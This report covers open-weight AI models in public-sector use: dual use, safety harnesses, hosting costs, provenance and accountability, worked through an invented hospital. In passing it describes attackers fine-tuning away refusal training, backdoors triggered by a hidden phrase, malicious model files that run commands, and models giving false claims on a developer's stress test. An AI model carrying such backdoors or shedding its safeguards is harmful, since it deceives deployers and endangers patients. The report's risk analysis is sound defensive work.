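# Open-weight AI models in high-stakes public work: dual use, safety harnesses and accountability

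## What open-weight models and safety harnesses are

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Most of the well-known ones are large language models, which take text, and often images or sound, as input and produce text. Some hospitals, ministries and charities use them for sensitive work, chiefly because patient files or case notes can then stay on machines the institution controls. Mistakes in that work can hurt people, so careful adopters add software checks and human review, which together form the model's safety harness. People who intend harm can download the same model and run it without a harness.

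### Weights, and what opening them means

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers inside it that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set them by training the model. It predicts pieces of text, and a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers slightly until the predictions improve. Inkling, a model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, has 975 billion parameters, but IBM explains that only 41 billion are active at a time. Engineers call this design a mixture of experts because the model routes each input to the parts best suited to it. Training is the expensive step, and anyone who has the finished weights can skip it.

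The developer of a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, keeps the model's weights on its own servers. Users send requests to those servers through an app or a programming interface (API) and receive only the answers. The developer can therefore block a user, fix a fault quickly or retire the model.

Lambert (2026), in the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, uses "open source" for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights, so that others can study and replicate them. Few models meet this standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Inkling is typical. Its Apache 2.0 licence is among the most permissive, but in the passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the company describes its training data only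 as public internet content, public repositories and some third-party datasets. Apertus, the Swiss national model, is more open, with public weights, data and training code. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall between the two, with much but not all of their data public. A hospital can run and alter an open-weight model, but without the training data it cannot check whether the model was trained on dosing guidance that doctors abandoned ten years ago.

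Some open-weight licences restrict how a model may be used, but users may not comply. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's terms explicitly prohibited.

### What a model family contains

Developers release models in families, with several sizes and versions under one name. Hedlin (2026) observes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. These eight families show the range in late 2026.

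| Family | Developer | Some open-weight members |
|---|---|---|
| GLM | Z.ai, also called Zhipu (China) | GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek (China) | V4-Pro, V4.1-Flash |
| Qwen | Alibaba (China) | Qwen3-235B-A22B, Qwen3.8 |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI (China) | K3, K3.1 Pro |
| Mistral | Mistral AI (France) | Mistral Large 4 |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab (US) | Inkling, Inkling-Small |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI (US) | gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b |
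| Apertus | Public consortium (Switzerland) | 8-billion and 70-billion versions |

Model names can indicate size and training. "235B-A22B" means the model has 235 billion parameters in total, of which 22 billion are active for any one piece of text. "Instruct" or "IT" marks a version trained to follow instructions. A base model has only learned to continue text, so it may respond to a question with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers then train it further to follow requests, hold a conversation and decline some requests. Much of a model's caution comes from this later training, so an institution that starts with a base model gets little of it.

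A model's size determines what hardware an institution needs. In the usual 16-bit format each parameter takes two bytes, so the full Inkling needs roughly 1,950 gigabytes of memory. All of it normally has to be loaded, even though only a small part is used at a time. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* describes a compressed four-bit version, which by the same arithmetic needs about a quarter of the memory, and a smaller model, Inkling-Small, with 276 billion parameters. Inkling-Small needs around 140 gigabytes when compressed the same way. Kimi K3.1 Pro is larger than either model, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

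Anyone may add to a model family by compressing or fine-tuning a released model. The result is called a derivative. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. A clinic might fine-tune a general model on discharge letters, and another clinic might download the result without knowing much about those letters.

A family name is therefore a poor guide to how a particular file behaves. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with a great deal of additional training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the share of false claims on Moonshot's own stress test fell from 23.4% for K3 to 8.3% for K3.1 Pro. A family name also doesn't show whether a model is open. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3-235B-A22B but offers Qwen3-Max only through its API.

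### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The best open-weight model is about three months behind closed models, by the newest general measurement. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a common index of test scores and measures each open-weight model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model; Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The laboratories may also have reached these scores earlier with models they didn't release.

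Epoch AI, a research group, used a different method and found a similar figure, an average of four months over the first part of 2026. That was 8 points on its index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Both numbers may make the open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. This is probably because developers tune their models, deliberately or not, toward tests they know. Figures from Amazon (2026) are consistent with that explanation. On DeepSWE, a common coding benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Ergo 74.2, both ahead of the closed Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.3. On tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which the company kept out of training, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3, Ergo 65.4 and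 Kimi 58.6. Amazon built both Ergo and this second test, so Ergo's lead over Kimi there deserves little weight, but its roughly 20-point deficit to Opus is harder to dismiss.

The gap is probably even wider for public institutions, because they may not be able to run the largest models. Mozilla put the best model that fits on a single server ten index points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor twenty-three below. The gap also varies by task. In a test of finding several facts scattered through a very long text, Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%, which is a concern for anyone planning to use a model on long patient records.

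The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed closed models by four to seven months in skill at attacking computer systems, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the four-month figure for short, separate tasks, where GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older, and the seven-month figure for long simulated attacks on a company network. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. The two groups used different tests, so the later estimate doesn't prove that the gap has widened since July.

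### Safeguards inside the model and checks around it

Built-in safeguards are safe behaviour that the developer trains into the weights. The most common is refusal, where the model declines to help with a request it has learned to treat as harmful. These safeguards come with the weights, so every user starts with them, but anyone who can edit the weights can weaken them. AISI describes refusal training as often easy to reverse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and GLM's developer Z.ai, warns that even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can unintentionally make a model less cautious.

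A safety harness is the set of software checks and human procedures around a model in one deployment. It might include a filter on what users may ask, a fixed rule that stops any dose above a limit, and a pharmacist who has to sign off. It often includes a guard model, which is a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as allowed or not under a stated policy. (Engineers also use "harness" to mean the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks, which may contain no safety checks.) Every check has a miss rate, the share of bad outputs it lets through, and a false-alarm rate, the share of sound outputs it flags. Residual risk is the expected harm that remains after all the checks.

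Developers of closed models can run these checks on their own servers, whatever the customer does, but those who deploy a downloaded model have to supply the checks themselves.

### Dual use and high-stakes work

A capability is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. A model that can identify lethal drug combinations can warn a pharmacist or inform a poisoner. The overlap is nearly complete in computer security, because defenders and attackers look for the same flaws. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis from Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, and that its skills can also help people secure their systems.

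Developers have tried to remove harmful capabilities from their models, and Moonshot's attempt suggests how hard that is. The company removed material related to cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training before the open release. Constantin reports that on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and the older K3 33.3%. Most of the improvement over K3 therefore remained, presumably because much of it comes from general programming ability. Whether a release like this makes the world more dangerous depends on its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible.

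A high-stakes domain is work in which an error can deprive someone of health, liberty, income or safety, such as prescribing medicine or deciding an asylum or disability benefit claim. In such work, a model can cause harm without anyone intending it. For example, it can injure a patient by misreading a kidney-function result, even if it would be no use to a criminal.

### One deployment, many copies

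A harness governs one deployment, and the weights can run anywhere else without it. Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model later but cannot withdraw an open one. An independent copy of Inkling, also titled *Inkling*, is already on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Its operator has no stated tie to Thinking Machines and adds no restrictions to the licence. If the company deleted its own page, that copy and the ones on private disks would remain. Similarly, a repaired version helps only those who choose to install it.

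The largest open-weight models can't be run just anywhere, because they require costly hardware and expertise. Tse and colleagues therefore expect well-resourced actors to account for most of the misuse risk at the frontier. Smaller models are easier to run. Public bodies also benefit from the permanence of released weights, because no supplier can change or retire the copy they depend on. The checks a public body builds protect the people it serves, but they have no effect on copies held by others.

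### An invented hospital, and who controls what

From here on, this report uses an invented example. A hospital group uses an assistant built on an open-weight model to draft 10,000 pieces of medication advice a month. A clinician must approve each draft before it reaches a patient.

Control over such a system lies in many hands:

- The developer chooses the training data and built-in safeguards, and decides whether to release the weights and on what terms. After release it controls only its later versions.
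- The distributor, such as Hugging Face, can remove a file from its own site.
- Whoever makes a derivative decides how to change the model and how much to disclose about the change.
- The integrator builds the working system: it picks the exact version, connects the medical records and writes the software checks.
- The deployer, here the hospital group, decides which tasks the system may do, who reviews its drafts and when to switch it off.
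- The clinician approves, corrects or rejects each draft, in whatever time the hospital allows for it.
- Regulators can set conditions for developers and deployers they can identify, which leaves out an anonymous downloader.
- The patient can question the advice, refuse it or complain, but may not know that a model drafted it.

One organisation often fills several of these roles. If the hospital group downloads GLM-5.3, fine-tunes it on its own records and writes the surrounding software, it has made a derivative and is both integrator and deployer. Its only supplier is then the model's developer, which cannot see what the group is doing with the model.

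## Choosing between a hosted closed model and an open-weight family

The hospital group has to decide where its model will run before anyone writes a safety check. If it chooses open weights, it then has to pick a family and a particular file within that family. Deciding in that order helps because the location limits which models the group can run. A hospital with a single server cannot run Kimi K3.1 Pro, however well that model scores.

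### Three places to run a model

An institution can use a closed model hosted by its developer or a partner cloud company, an open-weight model hosted by a third party, or an open-weight model run on the institution's own hardware. In the second arrangement, the third party loads the public weights onto its own machines and sells access. The three arrangements differ on eight points.

| | Closed model, hosted | Open-weight model, hosted by a third party | Open-weight model on own machines |
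|---|---|---|---|
| Data custody | Records leave; the supplier sets the retention terms | Records leave, but the institution chooses the host and country | Records stay inside |
| Continuity | The supplier or its government can end access | If one host stops, another can load the same file | Depends on the institution's hardware and staff |
| Fixed versions | The supplier decides when a version ends | A contract can name the exact file | The institution decides |
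| Inspection | Answers only | Anyone can download the same weights and test them | Full access to weights and logs |
| Language | Usually good in widely spoken languages | Fine-tuning possible if the host allows it | Fine-tuning possible |
| Cost | Grows with use | Grows with use | Mostly fixed |
| Capability | Highest | Some months behind | Some months behind, and limited by the hardware |
| Security burden | Mostly the supplier's | Shared | The institution's |

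The first column covers more than one product. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, offer governments a framework for this decision, drawing partly on their work on public models in Singapore and Switzerland. They point out that some vendors sell a dedicated instance of a model, which can run in a government-approved cloud and whose version doesn't change unexpectedly. People arguing for open weights often compare them with the ordinary shared API, but open weights have smaller advantages in custody and version control over a dedicated instance.

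### Data custody

The Swiss canton of Ticino is the clearest example of what an institution gains by keeping its data in-house. Its staff translate confidential documents between Italian, German, French and several other languages. They may use online tools such as DeepL, but they have to follow data protection rules and, where necessary, remove identifying details by hand first. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes the replacement, a fine-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter Apertus that runs on graphics processors in the canton's own data centre. Because the documents stay there, staff don't have to anonymise them. EPFL, a Swiss federal university, helped develop Apertus and is not a neutral judge of its quality, but this benefit comes from running the model locally, however well it translates.

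Austria is trying the same thing on a much larger scale. Its GovGPT platform runs Mistral's open-weight models in the federal data centre, and employees use them through Open WebUI, a free chat interface. According to Daily News' *Austria Rolls Out GovGPT AI Platform Using Mistral and Open WebUI*, a short unsigned notice, the platform is meant for up to 250,000 public employees to question documents, analyse electronic files and help answer parliamentary requests. That figure is the intended number of users, and it doesn't show how many people use the system or how often it is right.

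The supplier of a hosted closed model sets the terms for how long it keeps customers' data, and it can change them for reasons unrelated to the customer. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in 2026, it began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the change "carries real costs for us with customers". A hospital that sent patient records to the model would have them stored on another company's servers for a month.

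Closed models don't always require an institution to send its records outside a controlled environment. SkillsFuture Singapore, a public training agency, analyses 30,000 customer cases a quarter with a purchased model connected to a private database. Lu and colleagues report that both the data and the model's processing stay within a controlled environment, and that the work goes 62.5 times faster than before. Whether the weights are open or closed, the institution has to ask who can reach the machine that processes the records, because a third-party host of an open-weight model sees them too.

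Some public services also have little sensitive data to protect. Portugal's national chatbot, which explains more than 2,300 public services, requires no login or registration and holds no case files, though users may still type in personal details. If Portugal has a reason to run such a chatbot itself, it is mainly to avoid depending on a foreign supplier.

### Continuity and fixed versions

That kind of dependence was tested in June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. US Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a government order barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. It disabled both models for all customers the same day. Fortune (2026) independently reported the shutdown and identified the Commerce Department as the source of the order. The government cited national security. Anthropic said the letter gave no specifics, and that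 it understood the concern to be a narrow way to bypass Fable's safeguards.

Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the order ended on 30 June, 18 days later. Silicon Sands News (2026), a newsletter for technology investors, says the rule about foreigners also cut off Americans because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It adds that Fable 5 returned on 1 July and that the department kept the power to reimpose the controls.

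A hospital in Lyon or Leeds would have had no warning of an interruption like this and would have done nothing to cause it. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so a customer whose software could switch to an older one would have kept the service, with some loss of quality. A customer who had tuned every prompt and check to Fable 5 would have had more difficulty during that fortnight.

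A hospital with the weights on its own disks would not have been affected. It could still lose access to future versions, as there are signs that Chinese developers, who make most of the capable open-weight models, may become less free to release them. In July 2026, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, relayed a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on overseas access to their most advanced models. The most restrictive option reported was a ban on public release.

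Draft rules followed on 16 October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would place export controls on 23 AI technologies, including those in some models. The controls would cover deploying a model that contains restricted technology abroad, but not accessing it through an API, a website or an app. This is awkward for anyone who chose open weights for continuity, because the rules would treat remote access more leniently than possession of the model. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* interprets the draft as a possible turn away from China's long support for open release.

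But the same draft exempts technology that is already public through open releases, and it promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, after the draft appeared. Later that month, *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) celebrated the release, which a Communist Party newspaper would be unlikely to do if the leadership had decided to end open releases. A sudden stop looks less likely than a rule that keeps the strongest models at home and allows the release of slightly weaker ones. A hospital could manage with that for some years, because its copy would keep working, but it would get no repairs from the developer and would fall further behind newer models.

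Holding the weights also lets an institution keep a version fixed, which it needs to do if last year's test results are to describe this year's system. Silicon Sands News points out that the same weights can give different answers after compression, on different hardware or under a new release of the software that runs them. The hospital therefore has to record and freeze the weights, compression, hardware and software together. If a third party runs the model, the contract should name the weights file, the compression and the notice period for any change.

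With an open-weight model, the hospital can run as many tests as it likes on real records, without asking permission or sending any data elsewhere, and can repeat them on exactly the same model after an incident. Inspecting the weights themselves is less useful than it first appears, because nobody can find the cause of a bad answer by reading them, as a programmer might by reading source code.

### Answer quality and language

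A side-by-side comparison in Zurich gives the most direct public evidence on quality. Liip, a Swiss web company, runs ZüriCityGPT, a chatbot that answers questions from the city's official web pages. The main version uses OpenAI's closed GPT-4o-mini on Microsoft's European cloud. A parallel version has used the open-weight, 70-billion-parameter Apertus since September 2025, hosted by Infomaniak since April 2026. Everything else is the same, including the documents and search software. Liip (2026) gathered more than 39,000 conversations on the closed version and 3,400 on the open one over about eight months.

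| Liip's measure | GPT-4o-mini | Apertus-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 81% | 82% |
| Good answers | 72% | 55% |
| Faithfulness to the source documents (0 to 1) | 0.79 | 0.50 |

Apertus and GPT-4o-mini were equally likely to give an acceptable answer. In a further test, both gave acceptable answers to the same 20 questions, asked at the same time. But 20 questions are too few to establish much, because a system that fails one question in ten would still pass all 20 about 12% of the time. The 17-point difference in good answers is harder to attribute to chance. Apertus also tended to be long-winded, and when asked for Zurich's population it gave a figure from 2013, while GPT-4o-mini gave the current one. In a hospital, relying on old information in this way could lead to an outdated dose.

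Liip's faithfulness score marks down answers that wrongly claim to have no information, because they ignore documents the model was given. A score of 0.50 therefore doesn't mean that half the answers were invented. Apertus also did better than GPT-4o-mini on some questions. When asked about the rules of the city's waste dump, Apertus gave a detailed answer with sources and phone numbers, while GPT-4o-mini said it could not provide specific rules.

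Liip presents these numbers as a practical report, not as science. Users asked the two versions different questions, and the city's pages and the models' hosted endpoints changed over time. Liip matched similar questions afterwards to make the comparison fairer. It also sees the gap narrowing, since Apertus rose from 59% good answers in October 2025 to 63% in June 2026. Both figures are above Apertus's overall 55%, so either some months in between were worse or the samples differ. These two months are therefore weak evidence of a trend.

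The choice of models limits the comparison further. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and current closed models are far stronger. Apertus is one of the most transparent open-weight models but not one of the most capable. The test shows what an institution may give up for full transparency, but not the gap between the best closed and open-weight models, which other tests put at several months.

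Fine-tuning can recover part of the loss when the task is narrow. For Ticino, the local company Artificialy trained the small Apertus further on translation data, ending with examples that people had translated by hand. On the company's own benchmark, the small model scored 90% before this training and 94% after it. The untuned 70-billion version, almost nine times larger, scored 92%, and Meta's Llama Scout scored 91.4%. Artificialy also ran the test, and EPFL's account doesn't define the score. The trial with about 100 employees had not started when EPFL published its account. Translation for internal use is also an easier case than medication advice, because a clumsy translation rarely injures anyone.

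A large technology company operates Portugal's national chatbot. In *Sovereign AI-based Public Services Are Viable and Affordable*, Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) describe an alternative they built to run on local machines, using the national chatbot as the standard to match. They conclude that such services are technically feasible and economically sustainable with modest resources. According to *Governed Sovereign RAG for Public Administration* (2026), a study of a similar assistant in the Mexican state of Tlaxcala, the Portuguese design uses ten Nvidia L40 graphics processors to serve 100 to 500 simultaneous users. It runs Gervásio, a Portuguese-language model with 70-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions.

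Ten such processors together have about 480 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need some 1,400 gigabytes even after compression to four bits, so the Portuguese result supports the case for medium-sized open-weight models but is little evidence about the largest ones. The Tlaxcala assistant uses even smaller models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters. It runs on a single server without large graphics processors and handles light traffic and about 1,100 state records.

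The Portuguese system also has a filter that decides whether to answer a question, and the filter wrongly rejects 6% of legitimate questions. On a public information site, people whose questions are rejected can rephrase them or phone someone. Branco and colleagues set out to show that a local service of equal strength was viable, so another group should repeat the comparison before a ministry relies on it for anything more serious.

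### What it costs

Running a model in-house costs roughly the same whether people use it or not, while a host charges by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. The two bills are equal at a break-even volume:

break-even volume = monthly fixed cost ÷ hosted price per token

Suppose that running a model in-house costs 30,000 euros a month and a host charges 3 euros per million tokens. Hosting then costs the same as running the model in-house at 10 billion tokens a month (30,000 / 3 = 10,000 million), and is cheaper below that volume.

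The assumed price is realistic for a large open-weight model. Zhang (2026) reports in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* that the overseas price of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max is $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. A service that uses three input tokens for each output token would pay an average of $3 per million tokens.

The fixed cost is easier to underestimate. According to Silicon Sands News, an institution that runs its own machines has to provide security patches, spare capacity, repeated testing and the specialists to do this work. If the 30,000 euros pays only for hardware, power and space, staff costs are extra. The table assumes 8,000 euros a month for each engineer.

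| Assumed case | Fixed cost per month | Hosted price per million tokens | Break-even per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | €30,000 | €3 | 10 billion tokens |
| With two engineers | €46,000 | €3 | 15.3 billion |
| With five engineers, for cover at night and weekends | €70,000 | €3 | 23.3 billion |
| Hosted price falls by two-thirds | €30,000 | €1 | 30 billion |
| Small model on one cheap server | €4,000 | €0.30 | 13.3 billion |
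| Compared with a closed model at three times the price | €30,000 | €9 | 3.3 billion |

A smaller model is cheaper to run, but hosts also charge less for small models, which limits the saving. The last row reflects a real difference in price. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Moonshot charged a third as much for Kimi K3 as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5. An institution that would otherwise buy an expensive closed model breaks even sooner, although the two models differ in quality.

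The machines also have to be fast enough to process the work needed to break even. Ten billion tokens a month is about 3,900 tokens every second, day and night. If staff use the system only during 200 working hours a month, the rate is nearly 14,000 a second.

The hospital's usage is far below the break-even point. Suppose each draft takes 6,000 tokens, most of them from the patient's record. Ten thousand drafts a month then use 60 million tokens, for which a host would charge 180 euros, or under 2 cents a draft. Running the model in-house would cost 30,000 euros, or 3 euros a draft. Even with very long records, at 100,000 tokens a draft, the hosted bill would be 3,000 euros, a tenth of the in-house cost. Lu and colleagues likewise judge dedicated instances economical for sustained heavy use and expensive for light use.

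Self-hosting is more likely to break even when many people share the machines. If Austria spent 300,000 euros a month on GovGPT, ten times the hospital's assumed cost, it would break even against a host charging 3 euros per million tokens at 100 billion tokens a month. Across 250,000 employees, that is 400,000 tokens each, or around 20,000 per working day, roughly one long document. That is possible if most employees use it daily, but unlikely if only a tenth do. A single hospital group that wants its own machines should look for other departments or hospitals to share them with. Otherwise, it should treat the extra money as the price of custody and not expect savings.

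### How little developers' tests reveal

If the group chooses open weights, it next has to choose a family, and the obvious place to start is the developer's own safety testing, which is thin for most families. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American research institute RAND, proposes four approaches, PE1 to PE4, for evaluating open-weight models in proportion to their particular risks. It also examines how 37 families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 had been evaluated. Only one family fulfilled all four approaches, and most fulfilled none.

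*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) argues that existing evaluation practices developed around closed models. Testing a complete hosted service reveals little about a downloaded model, which comes without the host's filters. Testing the model as released also doesn't show how it will behave after someone modifies it, so the paper calls for tests of deliberately altered models.

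In a more informative test, evaluators modify the model as an attacker might, then measure it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that such worst-case testing is uncommon and that researchers still don't know how to estimate the worst case rigorously. Even a developer willing to run such a test would therefore have no settled procedure to follow.

RAND's result is about testing practice, so a family that fulfils none of the four may still draft sound medication advice. It also doesn't help much in ranking candidates, since nearly all of them fall short. The hospital therefore has to budget for its own tests and run them on the version it will use, after any fine-tuning and compression, because a good result for the original file doesn't carry over to an altered one.

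The hospital can still ask the developer, or check the published documents, to find out which exact file the developer tested. It can also find out whether the developer tested compressed versions, the model after fine-tuning, and languages other than English and Chinese. A developer that answers these questions has at least thought about how people use its files.

### Where the file came from

An institution that downloads a model gets a package containing the weights, settings, the component that cuts text into tokens, and sometimes small programs. The weights can't execute anything by themselves, but other parts of the package can. Files in an older format called pickle can run hidden commands when a computer opens them. Silicon Sands News reports that in early 2024 the security company JFrog found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face that exploited this. The main example gave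 an outsider control of the victim's machine before the model produced any text.

A newer format, safetensors, stores a model's weights in a form that cannot run commands, and an outside audit in 2023 found no critical flaw in it. The hospital should accept only that format. It should also compare the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, with the one the developer publishes, and open the file for the first time on a machine without an internet connection. A matching hash proves that nobody altered the file in transit, but the developer's original could still be flawed.

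Scanning helps, but its results are easy to misread. By April 2025, Hugging Face and the security company Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions and flagged problems in about 51,700 models. These flags were warnings to investigate, not confirmed attacks.

A harder problem is a hidden backdoor, which leaves a model behaving normally until a particular phrase appears in its input. A backdoor looks like any other numbers in the weights, and ordinary tests miss it unless they happen to include the phrase. Silicon Sands News, a secondary source on this, finds no public evidence of a backdoor in any named Chinese open-weight model and notes that a locally hosted model doesn't automatically send data back to its maker. The lack of evidence is weak reassurance because backdoors are so hard to find, so it is safer to limit what the model can do. A model that can only write drafts for a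 clinician does less damage when it misbehaves than one that can change a prescription.

Provenance matters most with variants made by users. Xinhua cites Hugging Face data showing that, in March 2026, Alibaba's models had more of these variants than Google's and Meta's combined. A popular family comes with ready-made tools and people who know it, but also with thousands of copies altered by strangers, some with names very close to the original's. A hospital that needs a compressed version should use the developer's own or make one itself.

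### Documentation and national bias

Ticino chose Apertus partly for its documentation. The canton's earlier translation tool ran on Mixtral, whose full training data Mistral has not published, and its head of systems said Apertus's greater openness was an important reason for the switch. Such documentation lets outsiders check whether a model was trained on the questions of a benchmark it later passed, or on much text in the language the institution uses.

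A model that its developer calls "open" may offer none of this. *Open and European language models* (2026), a guide that the Dutch research organisation TNO wrote for the Dutch government, warns of "open washing", in which developers advertise some open parts but withhold the information that scientists or lawyers would need. The guide sorts models into five levels of openness and groups the points a buyer should consider under openness, European characteristics, technical specifications and intended use. Its definition of a European model covers who governs the developer, where the data come from, where the model runs, and whether its training reflects European languages and values.

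By that standard, downloading a Chinese model onto a Dutch server gives only partial independence. CFG, a European think tank, argues that uncritical adoption of Chinese open-weight models replaces one dependency with another. The dependency is milder than with an API, since nobody can take the downloaded copy away. But the user still relies on the developer for successor models and on its choices about what the model learned.

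Those choices can show up as political bias. An asylum office that asks a Chinese model to summarise conditions in Xinjiang has reason to check the answer, and it should be just as wary of an American or European model on subjects where those countries have a stake. One workable test is to ask models from different countries the same factual questions in two or three languages, and have a specialist read the answers wherever they differ. Running the model locally doesn't remove a bias in the weights. Government tests of other qualities don't show whether a model is politically biased either. AISI's work on GLM-5.2, for example, measured the model's skill at hacking.

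In medicine, national bias is usually more mundane. Countries use different names for the same drug and different units for the same measurement. American laboratories report blood glucose in milligrams per decilitre and British ones in millimoles per litre, and the numbers differ by a factor of 18. A model trained mostly on American text may give an otherwise sound recommendation with the wrong threshold. The hospital can check for this in an afternoon with a few dozen of its own past cases, and it should do so for every model family it considers, wherever the developer is based.

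### A scorecard for the hospital

Running the model on its own machines would give the hospital custody of the records and the weights, but cost is a reason not to buy them for 10,000 drafts a month. If the law and the group's own policy allow a contracted host to process patient records, the best starting point is a medium-sized open-weight model at a host in the same jurisdiction, with a copy of the weights on the hospital's own disks. This costs little, keeps the version fixed and lets the hospital run the model elsewhere if the host fails. If the records may not go to an outside host, the group should buy machines and share them. A closed model on a dedicated instance is the better choice if it makes clearly fewer dangerous errors on the hospital's own cases, because a few months' difference in capability could matter more to patients than who holds the weights.

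The scorecard below applies to any candidate. The thresholds are examples that the hospital would set for itself.

| Point to check | Evidence to ask for | Reject or rethink if |
|---|---|---|
| Data custody | A list of everyone who can reach the records, and for how long | The supplier keeps records longer than the hospital's rules allow |
| Continuity | A timed rehearsal of a switch to a second model | The switch takes longer than clinicians can work without the assistant |
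| Fixed version | A record of the file, compression and software versions | The host can change any of them without notice |
| Accuracy | Results on 300 past cases that pharmacists have already judged | It makes more dangerous errors than the best alternative |
| Language and units | The same cases in each language the hospital uses | It mixes up drug names or units |
| Cost | A full monthly sum that includes staff | The group counted on savings at 60 million tokens a month |
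| File | Safetensors format, matching hash, known publisher | The file is a stranger's derivative with no record of the changes |
| Developer's testing | Published results for the exact version | The developer tested only its own hosted service and the hospital has no budget for tests |
| Documentation | A description of the training data and known weaknesses | Nobody can say what the model trained on and a documented rival does as well |

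## Whether public-interest use adds to misuse by others

A public body might use weights that are already public, publish a model or dataset of its own, or do work that itself requires hazardous knowledge. The risks differ so much that the hospital group's board should decide on each one separately. A board member may object that criminals can download the same model the group plans to use, and that a respected institution's use of it will improve the model's reputation, but this objection combines all three activities.

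### Using weights that are already public

The hospital's download of GLM-5.3 does not help criminals, because anyone can download the same file from the same page whether or not a hospital has done so.

Carelessness could change that, because a criminal without the hardware for the largest models would value access to someone else's. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects a black market in access to strong open-weight models, like the existing ones in malware and stolen passwords. Access to an unprotected hospital server could be sold there. Access controls and usage logs would prevent most of this, and the hospital needs them anyway to protect its records.

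The effect on demand is harder to dismiss. Developers release models partly because people use them, so each adopter gives them slightly more reason to release the next one. The hospital's payments would be trivial, however. At Z.ai's prices for GLM-5.3, 60 million tokens a month would cost about $130, or about $1,500 a year. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, about 70,000 times as much. If the hospital runs the weights itself, it pays Z.ai nothing.

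Reputation may matter more than fees. CAISI also reports that Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion at its stock market listing in January 2026 to $65 billion in mid-July. Investors who pay about 600 times annual revenue expect growth, and news that a national health service relied on GLM would encourage them.

One hospital's share of this effect is still small. Suppose that 1,000 institutions, by adopting open-weight models, together bring the next release forward by 30 days. Each institution is then responsible for about 43 minutes, while a health ministry whose guidance led all 1,000 to adopt the models is responsible for the full 30 days. Institutions that depend on open weights may also lobby against limits on future releases, including those of models far more dangerous than the ones they use.

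But a buyer can also influence which developers prosper. The hospital can favour developers that test modified versions of their models before release, and tell the others why it did not choose them. Boycotting open weights would give up that influence and hardly slow developers that have plenty of commercial customers. A single hospital's effect on demand is a reason to choose the developer carefully, but it is too small to justify avoiding open-weight models.

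### Marginal risk and its baseline

How much it matters if adopters encourage another release depends on that release's marginal risk:

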